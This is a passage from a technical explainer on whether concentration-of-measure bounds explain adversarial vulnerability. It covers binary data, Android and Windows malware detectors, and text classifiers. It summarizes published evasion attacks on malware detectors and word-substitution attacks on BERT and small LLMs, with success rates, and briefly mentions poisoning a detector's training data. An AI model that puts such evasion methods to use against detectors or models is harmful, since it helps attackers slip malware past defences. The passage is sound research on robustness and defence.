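| Probability of a 1 | Average number of ones | Flips to the error region | Distance between two inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 1,163 | 500,000 | 0.23% |
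| 0.1 | 100,000 | 698 | 180,000 | 0.39% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 231 | 19,800 | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 74 | 1,998 | 3.7% |
| 0.00005 | 50 | 16 | 100 | 16% |

Bits that are 1 in a tenth of inputs pass this check because the count is still close to √n, but bits that are 1 in only one of 20,000 inputs fail because the √n bound is far too high to be a useful estimate. Sixteen flips is also a bigger change than it seems, because it equals about a third of the number of ones in a typical input.

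Harper's theorem doesn't tell us whether a threshold is the slowest-expanding shape here, since the strings no longer have equal probabilities. No other shape can be much slower, though. Freedman's inequality is a relative of McDiarmid's that takes account of the variance V of the number of ones. It implies that the mean distance a to an error region of measure μ satisfies

a² ≤ 2 ln(1/μ) × (V + a/3).

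With V = 50 and μ = 1%, the mean distance is at most about 23 flips. Applying the inequality again shows that at least half of all inputs are within 31 flips.

### How strongly do the features depend on each other?

Dependence within small groups of features weakens the bound only to a limited extent. Suppose 10,000 bits form 1,000 independent blocks of ten, and the bits within a block can depend on each other in any way. If each block is treated as one feature, 99% of inputs are within 96 block changes of a 1% error region, which is at most 960 flips. In general, dependence within blocks of b bits multiplies the McDiarmid bound by at most √b.

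Another sufficient condition is a limit on how much more probable any input can be than under the uniform distribution. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use it in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose a class's probability density is never more than U times the uniform density, and the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the space. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2U × exp(−r²/n), a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within r pixel changes of another label.

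The same idea works for bits and error regions. If no string has more than U times its uniform probability, an error region containing 1% of the data fills at least 0.01/U of the cube. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a number of flips that leaves at most 0.01/U of the cube, and so at most 1% of the data, out of reach:

r = √(2n ln(100U)).

For 10,000 bits, U = 1 gives the earlier bound of 304 flips. A checksum bit that makes the number of ones even doubles the probability of every permitted string, so U = 2 and the bound rises only to 326. With U = 2^100, the bound is 1,216 flips. At about U = 2^1,800, it reaches 5,000 flips, the typical distance between two random strings, and is no longer useful.

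A lossless file-compression program gives a quick test. If it shortens typical inputs by s bits, U must be at least about 2^s, because there are too few short files for every input to be rare. Data that shrink by more than 18% therefore fail the test. Such data may still be concentrated, as blocks of ten identical bits are, but proving it requires a different argument.

A weaker condition, which Gourdeau and colleagues use for their results on learning conjunctions, is that the distribution is log-Lipschitz. A distribution D is α-log-Lipschitz if any two strings x and x' that differ in one bit satisfy

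|log D(x) − log D(x')| ≤ log α.

In other words, flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a factor of α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Under this condition, every string can occur, and even if we know all the other bits, the probability that a given bit is 1 lies between 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α). With α = 9, this range is 10% to 90%.

A log-Lipschitz distribution may not be concentrated. Independent bits that are each 1 with probability 10% have α = 9, and the √n bound holds for them. If 99% of inputs come from this distribution and 1% come from one whose independent bits are each 1 with probability 90%, the mixture also has α = 9, because one flip changes the probability under either distribution by a factor of 9. If a classifier for 10,000 bits errs exactly when most bits are 1, its error rate on this mixture is 1%, but a typical input has about 1,000 ones and is about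 4,000 flips from an error.

Even when α is very close to 1, the uniform bound can fail if n is large. If the two sources produce ones with probabilities of 49% and 51%, α is 1.04. With a million bits, a typical input is about 10,000 flips from the same kind of error region, nearly nine times the distance under the uniform distribution.

### Data that escape the bound completely

Gourdeau and colleagues' repetition code shows that some data distributions do not inherit the bound. Each input is a random message with every bit repeated 2k + 1 times, and the classifier recovers each message bit by majority vote among its copies. If an adversary flips k bits, at least k + 1 copies of every message bit are still correct, so the classifier recovers the message.

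With 10 message bits and k = 500, each input has 10,010 bits. The label is the first message bit, so each class has measure 1/2. Flipping any 500 bits of a real input cannot change the classifier's decision. If the inputs were uniformly random, about 117 flips would be enough to change any evenly split classifier's prediction on at least 98% of them.

The error-region risk doesn't grow either. Suppose the correct label of every string depends only on its decoded message, and the classifier is wrong for 10 of the 1,024 messages. Its error rate is 0.98%, and the risk stays at that level for every budget up to 500 flips.

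Harper's theorem still holds for the set of all 10,010-bit strings. In most of them, each block has nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones, and flipping about 13 bits on average changes the first decoded bit. But only 1,024 of the strings are real inputs, and any two of those differ in at least 1,001 bits.

A little repetition barely changes the bound. If 10,000 random message bits each appear three times, changing one message bit takes two flips. Whichever 1% of messages the classifier gets wrong, an adversary can therefore move half of the inputs into that set with at most 234 flips, compared with about 202 for 30,000 uniformly random bits.

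A distribution can escape the bound with less sparse data than in the first example, because some codes are more efficient than repetition. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes, can withstand k flips using about m + k log m bits to encode an m-bit message. For 1,000 message bits and 100 flips, this is roughly 2,000 bits, compared with 201,000 for repetition.

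Shafahi and colleagues similarly enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing every pixel with a square of identical pixels. They proved that doubling an image's width and height exactly doubles the Euclidean distance needed to fool every possible classifier, so that distance stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinary training nevertheless produced classifiers that were easier to fool at higher resolutions. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples followed the predicted doubling, so the weakness came from ordinary training rather than the number of dimensions.

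### Cubes of variants

It is also possible to construct a uniform distribution on a cube. For example, a fraudulent invoice might have 100 optional elements, such as a logo, a reference line or a second address. Including or omitting each element gives 2^100 variants, which form a Boolean hypercube. If a fair coin flip decides each element, Harper's theorem applies exactly, with n = 100. If a fraud detector misses 1% of the variants, at least half of all variants are within 12 changes of one it misses, and at least 99% are within 24.

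Every variant is fraudulent, so flipping a switch never changes the correct label. The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions therefore agree among the variants, but they cannot usefully agree on a cube that contains both classes.

The original invoice, with all 100 elements off, need not be a typical variant. Suppose the detector misses exactly the variants with at least 62 elements on, which are 1.05% of the total. A variant with 50 elements on is 12 switches from a miss, but the original is 62 switches away. The guarantee is useful to an adversary only if they can start from a random variant instead of the original.

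The error rate in this calculation is the share of random variants that the detector misses, which an ordinary test set doesn't measure. If some elements work only in combination, the permitted variants no longer include every point of the cube, so the checks for dependence apply again.

### Estimates from image data

When no theoretical condition shows whether a distribution inherits the bound, researchers can try to estimate concentration from a sample. They look for the region that expands least among all error regions of a given measure. If even that region expands to cover most of the data, every classifier with the same error rate is vulnerable.

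The search has to exclude regions fitted to individual sampled strings. In a million uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, the nearest neighbour of a given string is about 4,760 flips away. An error region made up of 1% of the sampled strings therefore seems not to grow at all when expanded by 117 flips, because the expansion reaches no other sampled strings. But by Harper's theorem, the same expansion makes any region of measure 1% grow to at least half of the cube.

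Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, dealt with this by searching only simple shapes. For an adversary who can change every pixel by a limited amount, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. They proved that the best such region approaches the true minimum as the number of boxes T grows, if the sample contains at least T^4 images. Their practical algorithm does not always find the best region.

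They tested the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, they found a region that grew from 5.9% of the images to 18.1%. A second region, chosen to have an error rate close to that of a leading robust classifier, grew to 29.2%, while attacks on the classifier succeeded on 53.0% of images. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where the region grew to 8.3% and attacks succeeded on 10.7% of images.

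Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, each containing all points on one side of a flat boundary. The distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula, and for some normal distributions half-spaces are provably the slowest-expanding sets. The table compares the two methods on images that the searches did not use.

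| Data | Target error rate | Largest change per pixel | After expansion, boxes | After expansion, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| Artificial normal data | 5% | 1 standard deviation | 89.8% | 26.4% |

For the artificial data, the true minimum is about 26%, so the half-spaces came very close to it and the boxes overestimated it more than threefold. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of vulnerability in these image datasets.

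Finding a region that expands slowly shows that an imperfect classifier for this data need not be vulnerable. If a search finds no such region, that is only weak evidence that every imperfect classifier is vulnerable, because a better search might still find one. For example, searching over half-spaces succeeded where searching over boxes had failed.

Zhang and Evans (2021) objected in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that the slowest-expanding region may be one that no sensible classifier would get wrong. If two classes form separate, normally distributed clusters, for example, that region can lie on the far side of one cluster, where the correct label is obvious. Real classifiers make more of their mistakes on ambiguous images.

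They measured ambiguity using labels that many people gave the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their score is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 1 when another label is equally popular. The average score was below 0.1 across all images but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust models misclassified. For classifiers with an error rate of 8%, restricting the search to regions with a score of at least 0.17 lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best model at the time achieved 66% robust accuracy. The 82% figure comes from a search, so the true limit could be higher.

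More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether image classes satisfy the density condition of Shafahi and colleagues. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The density bound guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per pixel value is roughly λ/π or more. The changes that fooled their networks typically had a mean square of 0.0001 or less, thousands of times smaller than that threshold.

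These volumes are rough estimates. The seed collection had only 300 photographs per class, and the researchers used rotations, crops and other alterations to make at least 30,000. A small volume is not enough for robustness, because the classes must also be far apart, which the researchers could not test.

Yet for a network that used the image encoder CLIP, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of seed images fell tenfold as image size increased from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Vulnerability can therefore increase with dimension even where the concentration bound gives no guarantee.

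### What a measurement on binary data would need

None of these studies measured binary features or text tokens, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, also describes estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For binary data, the search must use regions whose Hamming distance from an input is easy to compute. In one suitable family, each region has a fixed pattern on some of the positions and contains every string with at most b mismatches there. The region is a Hamming ball if the pattern covers all positions, and a subcube if b = 0. An input with m mismatches is at distance max(0, m − b) from the region.

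Testing one candidate region is easy. A researcher can choose the region using one part of the data, then measure it and its expansion on the rest. With 10,000 held-out inputs, the uncertainty in a measure of 1% is about 0.2 percentage points. Running the same test on uniformly random strings would reveal a faulty method, because every region with a true measure of 1% must grow to at least half of the cube after 117 flips.

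Showing that binary data *are* concentrated is much harder, because the claim covers every error region. The proof must use the structure of the distribution, such as independence between blocks or a limit on the density. For text, the researcher must also choose a distance, such as the number of replaced tokens, and decide how to count insertions and deletions. In either case, the search should exclude changes the adversary could not make.

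### Do the limits bind in practice?

Shafahi and colleagues give evidence that image distributions may inherit the bound, at least when the images are complex. They compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions and also ten classes. The photograph classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels are less correlated in the photographs, so the images spread over more of the space. The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to a lower fundamental limit on robustness. But the photographs are also harder to classify even without an attack, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

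The opposite view is that real data are too clustered for the limits to matter. The half-space results support this directly by showing regions of realistic size that hardly expand. This view is better supported for the standard image collections, but even when a region expands slowly, there may be no training method that can produce a classifier whose errors all fall inside it.

The image results mostly concern small changes to every pixel, whereas a bit either flips or stays the same, so they do not settle the question for binary data. A claim that the √n bound holds for a particular binary data set needs separate evidence that the data are spread out, and a claim that it fails needs an example of a region that expands slowly under bit flips.

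## Applying the bound to malware detectors

Many malware detectors inspect a program without running it and record which of a long list of features it has. Each feature gets one bit, which is 1 if the program has that feature, so Harper's theorem seems to apply directly to the resulting string of bits. Many Android malware detectors use the features of DREBIN, a detector from 2014. Some come from the manifest, a file that declares the permissions, hardware and components the app needs. Others come from the code, such as calls to sensitive system functions and the network addresses it contains.

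### The theorem at face value

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) uses a collection of apps with 1,461,078 DREBIN features. The square root of that number is about 1,209. For a detector with a 1% error rate, the normal formula implies that half of all inputs are within 1.163 × 1,209, or about 1,406, flips of an error, which is about 0.1% of the bits.

The result depends on how many features the developers keep. The original DREBIN data had 545,333 features, for which the formula gives 859 flips. Many later detectors keep only 10,000, for which it gives 117. The apps are the same whichever feature list a developer uses, so the higher figure does not mean that an attacker has to do more work.

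### What published attacks achieved

An early example is a 2017 neural network that used all 545,333 features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) calls it DeepDrebin. Its developers attacked it by adding at most 20 features, all manifest declarations, to each malicious app. Between 63% and 69% of the malware that the network had detected then passed as harmless, depending on the mix of apps in training. With 20 flips and a 1% error rate, Harper's theorem guarantees only that the risk is at least 1.2%.

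More recent attacks need fewer changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested an undefended network and seven defended ones on 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. It used the 10,000 most frequent features, apart from some that are easy to change, and assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The table shows the undefended network and the three strongest defended ones, which were all trained on adversarial examples.

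| Detector | False alarms without attack | Evaded within 10 changes | Within 50 | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |

The other four defences use a second model to spot altered inputs. Against each of them, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of malicious apps within ten changes.

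The undefended network misclassifies 2.6% of apps when nobody attacks it. On 10,000 uniformly random bits, that error rate guarantees a risk of 4.1% after ten flips, and reaching 50% takes 97. In the experiment, ten changes were enough for 94.8% of malicious apps. (The two percentages are not of quite the same thing, since the theorem counts all inputs and the experiment counts only malware.)

Even these measured figures may overstate robustness. In earlier tests, PAD-SMA kept more than 83% accuracy against 15 other attacks that had no limit on the number of changes. The new attack reduced its accuracy to about 5%.

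Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a competition on robust Android malware detection for the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test set contained 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector could raise false alarms on at most 1% of the harmless ones. In one track, the attack changed up to 25, 50 or 100 bits of the feature vector, and could add certain types of feature but not remove them. In another track, the attack altered the app files themselves. The next table gives the share of malware that each detector still caught.

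| Detector | No attack | 25 changed bits | 50 | 100 | App files, up to 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |

DeepTrust, which won the first track, passes an app through a series of differently trained networks until one makes the decision. It was not an official entrant in the track with app files, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report its result there too. For 1,461,078 uniformly random bits and a 1% error rate, the guaranteed risk after 100 flips is only 1.5%.

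DeepTrust scored 77.7% on app files against an attacker who did not know the model or its features. In *DroidBreaker* (2026), an attack with full knowledge of the detector evaded DREBIN and SecSVM every time using real apps. It changed an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for SecSVM, the same as an attack on the feature vectors alone. High detection rates on app files may therefore be due as much to weak attacks as to the difficulty of altering a program.

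### Why so few changes are enough

These results are consistent with Harper's theorem, but the theorem does not explain them, because it guarantees almost nothing at budgets this small.

Herzog and colleagues give a more direct explanation. A linear detector assigns a weight to each feature and adds up the weights of the features an app contains. The first layer of an ordinary neural network also computes sums. Suppose an app has two malicious features with weights 3 and 2, and the detector raises an alarm when the total is above 0. Adding a harmless feature with weight −6 brings the total down to −1, so the detector raises no alarm even though both malicious features are still present. This can happen whether the detector uses three features or a million.

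Their experiments also include an attack that adds fragments of code from harmless apps at random, with no knowledge of the detector. Adding up to 100 fragments per app let 62.3% of previously detected malware evade detection, averaged over all the detectors except the monotone ones described below. Concentration of measure implies only that a well-chosen set of flips exists, so it cannot explain why random additions succeed.

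### Real apps are not random strings

A uniformly random string of 1,461,078 bits has about 730,500 ones, but real apps have far fewer. In Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps from Google Play, the median app has 199 features, 98% of apps have between 24 and 636, and the largest has 36,265. Strings with at most 36,265 ones make up about one part in 10^366,000 of the cube, so a test on real apps cannot measure the error rate that the theorem uses.

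The flip count of 1,406 is also too large to be informative. Two apps with 199 features each differ in at most 398 positions, and two with 636 features each differ in at most 1,272, so an attacker with 1,406 flips could turn the feature vector of almost any app into that of almost any other.

Using a shorter list of features does not solve this problem. A 10,000-feature list that Herzog and colleagues use retains about 28% of a typical app's features, or roughly 55. The 117 flips from the theorem still outnumber the retained features of two typical apps combined.

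The bounds for bits that are rarely 1 would give a smaller count, but they assume independent features, and DREBIN features depend on each other. An app that calls a protected system function normally also requests the matching permission, and one fragment of code can add many features at once.

### Feature space and problem space

Researchers distinguish between the feature space, which contains the bit vectors, and the problem space, which contains the actual programs. Computing an app's vector is easy, but building an app with a given vector may be impossible. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues note that an attack in feature space can find a vector that the detector accepts even though no working malicious app has it.

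Herzog and colleagues take four conditions for a realistic problem-space attack from earlier work. The attacker must be able to make the change, the app must keep its malicious function, the result must be plausible, and the change must survive any preprocessing before detection.

These conditions make the number of flips a poor measure of effort. A single edit that adds a block of code may flip dozens of bits, while flipping one particular bit may require rewriting the program. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) go further and argue that the size of the change hardly matters for malware. An altered photograph has to look normal to a person, but the victim of malware never looks at its code. An attacker may be able to add a thousand features but not remove one, because removing an imported function can require source code that buyers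 of ready-made malware do not have.

The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions agree for attacks on malware because the modified program must stay malicious. They may disagree when applied to feature vectors instead of programs, since a harmless program and a malicious one can have the same features, in which case a detector that sees only the vector cannot classify both correctly.

### When features can only be added

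Suppose an adversary can turn zeros into ones but not ones into zeros, and the error region is a Hamming ball around the all-zeros vector, meaning all strings with at most k ones. Every string outside the ball has more than k ones, and the adversary can only add more. It therefore can't move any of these strings into the ball, however many bits it flips, so a 1% error rate stays at 1%.

If the ball is centred on the all-ones vector instead, it contains the strings with at most k zeros. Each addition removes a zero, so the ball expands as it does when bits can flip in both directions.

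Adding features to a string outside an error region cannot produce a string inside it if the region is a down-set, meaning that removing features from any member always gives another member. Suppose that adding features to a string x gives a member of the region. Removing those features gives x again, so x was already in the region. The converse also holds, because if removing features from a member gives a string outside the region, adding them back is a successful attack.

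The next table compares five error regions that each contain about 1/128 of all strings, for 10,000 uniformly random bits.

| Error region | Flips in both directions to reach half of inputs | Additions to reach half of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around all zeros | 121 | impossible |
| Ball around all ones | 121 | 121 |
| Seven particular bits are all 0 | 3 | impossible |
| Seven particular bits are all 1 | 3 | 3 |
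| Random set | 1 | 1 |

Harper's theorem has no useful counterpart for attacks that only add features. The first m strings of the simplicial order expand least under ordinary flips. They also form a down-set for every m, because removing a feature from a string always gives an earlier one. So for any error rate, there is an error region of that size that additions do not expand at all.

### Monotone detectors

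A malware detector is monotone if its score never falls when an app gains features. A malicious app that scores above the alarm threshold therefore stays above it after any number of additions. This guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the detector completely, because it applies to every choice of additions. The feature vectors that the detector passes as harmless form a down-set.

The simplest monotone detector is a weighted sum without negative weights. MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, uses a text model to convert each feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small network turns into 200 measurements. For each measurement, the detector keeps only the highest value among all of the app's features, and it adds up these maxima using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but cannot lower it. In the example with values 3, 2 and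 −6, the sum is −1, but the maximum is still 3.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on Hypercube apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 30 later months, retraining every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. The table shows ordinary detectors and their monotone versions. Evasion rates are for an attacker who has full knowledge of the detector and can add up to 100 code fragments.

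| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evaded, ordinary | Evaded, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets and its ordinary version | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

The monotone versions are less accurate because they cannot use evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one and some others, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. According to Herzog and colleagues, 32% of malware is in this position with a list of 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000, and 3% when the detector can use every feature. Using every feature also helps with new apps, because 85% of the distinct features in the later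 months never occurred in the training year.

The drop in detection also occurs outside Android. An earlier monotone detector for Windows programs, which Incer and colleagues built in 2018, detected about 13% less malware.

Whether the guarantee is worth the lower F1 score depends on how many attackers adapt to the detector. In one test, Herzog and colleagues modified every malicious app and included the modified apps in the monthly retraining. The F1 score of the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7%, and to 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being selected for labelling. The monotone version stayed at 38.4% in both cases. In this test, it scored about ten points lower than the ordinary version when no apps were modified, and two to eight points higher when all malicious apps were.

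The guarantee does not cover removals. Attackers can remove or disguise some features of an app, and Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of their tests. A monotone score still helps, because adding features cannot lower it. The final score is therefore at least that of the original app without the removed features, so only the removals need checking.

For example, suppose a linear detector has no negative weights, gives an app's six features the weights 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and raises an alarm when the total is at least 4. This app's total is 10. Removing the two heaviest features leaves 5, and removing the three heaviest leaves 3. The detector therefore still flags the app after any number of additions combined with up to two removals.

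Monotonicity also does not help catch malware that the detector misses to begin with. It does not protect the training data either. An attacker could plant harmless apps with malicious-looking features there so that the detector learns to treat those features as benign.

### Certified robustness by design

An attacker may still evade a monotone classifier by lowering its features. Gimenez and colleagues list the changes an attacker can make to a program, and call a detector robust if no sequence of these changes turns a malicious verdict into a harmless one. They prove that a detector is robust if these changes never lower any feature and the classifier's score never falls when a feature rises.

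Many common features fail the first condition. For example, the share of a file's bytes with a particular value falls whenever someone adds other bytes. The standard EMBER feature set for Windows programs includes such shares. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions.

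They ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malware samples for each model and counted the samples that the detector still caught under all eight. They measured ordinary performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

| Features | Model | ROC AUC | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
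| 40 chosen by hand | boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER without features that attacks had lowered | monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

On the full EMBER features, making the trees monotone reduced accuracy without improving robustness. With the 40 features, the monotone trees are certified, but they rank programs much less accurately than the random forest, which resisted all but 1.5% of the attacks. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise. Its robustness is unproven, though, so a new attack could do much better. Even if every attack on 200 samples failed, the true evasion rate for the same attacks could be up to about 1.5%.

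They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. For example, the detector's own verdict, 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious, can serve as the only feature. Robustness means that no allowed change lowers this feature, and a classifier that outputs it is monotone. So restricting the search to monotone classifiers does not rule out any accurate robust detector. But the argument doesn't show how to find suitable features, since the feature it uses is the output of a finished detector.

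Their system ERDALT tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. When an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT looks for combinations like this sum and feeds them to a monotone network. It reached a ROC AUC of 93.0% on EMBER and still detected 96.0% of the attacked samples. It would be certified only if its training examples included every kind of change that attackers can make, and if each kind had only finitely many possible effects on the features.

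These guarantees hold for any number of changes of the listed kinds, whereas those of randomised smoothing hold only up to a set budget. Limiting the kinds of change suits malware better, but the certificate doesn't cover changes missing from the list. An attacker who has the source code can reduce even the 40 features chosen by hand.

### Which parts of the limit carry over

The figure of 1,406 flips does not carry over to Android malware. It relies on a distribution that does not resemble real apps, and it exceeds both the number of changes that attacks need and the distance between most apps. The broader conclusion that every imperfect detector must become much worse as the budget grows does not carry over either. If attackers can only add features, attacks do not increase the amount of malware that a monotone detector misses.

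The theorem does apply to a cube of program variants in which attackers can switch options on or off independently, as with the fraudulent invoice. But if every option only adds features, a monotone detector that catches the original program, with all options off, also catches every variant. One test of the original is therefore enough to certify the whole cube.

The idea of an expanding error region is still useful for other detectors if the expansion includes only changes an attacker can make. The length of the feature vector and the ordinary error rate do not determine the size of the expanded region, so estimating it requires strong attacks on working programs.

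## Applying the bound to text classifiers

A text classifier usually takes a list of tokens as input, where each token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^n possible strings of n tokens. Hamming distance here counts differing tokens instead of differing bits, so a single change can replace a token with any other in the vocabulary.

### Vocabulary size and text length

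The McDiarmid bound does not depend on the vocabulary size V, because replacing one token changes the distance to the error region by at most 1 for any V. If the tokens are independent, 99% of n-token inputs are therefore within about 3.04√n replacements of an error region that contains 1% of inputs.

A large vocabulary does not improve the adversary's worst case either. Suppose the tokens are uniformly random, and the classifier errs when too few of them come from a fixed half of the vocabulary. Each token then acts like a fair bit and the error region like a Hamming ball, so the adversary needs as many replacements as it would need bit flips on the Boolean hypercube. The vocabulary size V does matter for other error regions. When V is 50,000, about a million strings can be reached from a 20-token string by replacing one token. If 1% of all strings were errors, scattered at random, about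 10,000 of those million would be errors for nearly every starting string.

The length of the text matters much more. With the binary constant of 1.163 for illustration, half of all strings are within about 5 replacements of a 1% error region if they have 20 words, 18 if they have 250, and 52 if they have 2,000. That is a quarter of a short message, 7% of a long review and under 3% of a long article. Replacing 5 words out of 20 usually produces a different sentence, so the bound does not show that small changes are enough for short texts. (McDiarmid's inequality gives about 9 words out of 20 and 33 out of 250.)

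### Readable text is a vanishing share of all strings

The main obstacle to using the bound is that almost no token strings are readable. Suppose that, at each position in a text of 250 tokens, 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens could sensibly come next. Even on this generous assumption, only about one string in 10^425 is readable. A classifier's error rate on uniformly random strings could therefore be negligible even if it misclassified every readable text, or 50% even if it classified every readable text correctly.

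If the classifier errs only on readable text, its error region has measure at most 10^−425. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that the average distance to an error is at most 350 token replacements. This bound is useless for a text of 250 tokens, where the distance can never exceed 250.

Measuring the error rate on real texts instead does not help, because their tokens depend on each other. The density test used earlier for bits also fails, because for 250 tokens it gives a useful bound only if no text is more than about 10^52 times as probable as under the uniform distribution. All the probability falls on a fraction 10^-425 of the strings, so some texts must exceed that limit by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

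### Synonyms, insertions and deletions

An adversary who wants a spam message to work or a review to keep its meaning cannot use most word replacements. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certified robustness, defines the allowed replacements with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. A word's synonyms are its k nearest neighbours within a set distance. The adversary may replace any number of words, but only with their synonyms. A certificate must show that the prediction stays the same for every resulting text. With 50 replaceable words and 8 synonyms for each, there are 9^50 such texts, or about 5 × 10^47.

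Concentration does apply inside this set if we choose each word independently, as with the fraudulent invoice. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the variants, 99% of all variants are within about 21 replacements of a mislabelled one. But the original text, like the original invoice, may be much further from one.

Words that are close in an embedding space can differ in meaning, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. Replacing one word can change a text's correct label, so the definition of an adversarial example matters even when only one replacement is allowed.

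Insertions and deletions require a different distance. Adding a word at the start of a text moves every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison would count nearly all the words as changed. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. For texts of equal length, it is never more than the Hamming distance. An upper bound on the replacements an adversary needs is therefore also an upper bound on the edits, but a certificate of robustness to replacements alone does not guarantee robustness to insertions or deletions.

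### How many words attacks change

TextFooler, an attack from 2020, set the pattern for many later ones. According to *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), it removes each word in turn to see how much the classifier's confidence falls, then replaces the most important words with similar ones until the prediction changes.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label. It searches for a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same while other words are masked at random, then replaces the words in that set with near neighbours. The experiments allowed 100 queries per text. The table gives the attack's success rate, followed by the average share of words changed.

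| Classifier | Yelp reviews (133 words) | Amazon reviews (79 words) | Yahoo questions (151 words) | MR film reviews (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7%, 1.0% | 15.5%, 2.2% | 39.7%, 1.9% | 47.5%, 5.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, not trained for the task | 39.8%, 0.6% | 34.9%, 1.2% | 88.7%, 1.0% | 62.2%, 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, not trained for the task | 16.1%, 1.0% | 21.8%, 1.7% | 93.5%, 1.1% | 44.1%, 6.4% |
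| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained for the task | 3.9%, 1.6% | 6.5%, 2.0% | 46.2%, 1.2% | 32.1%, 6.4% |

At the average lengths, these shares amount to about one to three words. The binary constant would give about 5 words for the film reviews and 13 for the Yelp reviews. However, the attack fails on most texts, and more queries would raise its success rate. The highest rates, for Yahoo questions, are weak evidence because the two untrained models answered only 20% and 24% of those correctly before the attack. The Gemma and Qwen language models tested have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the results may not carry over to those.

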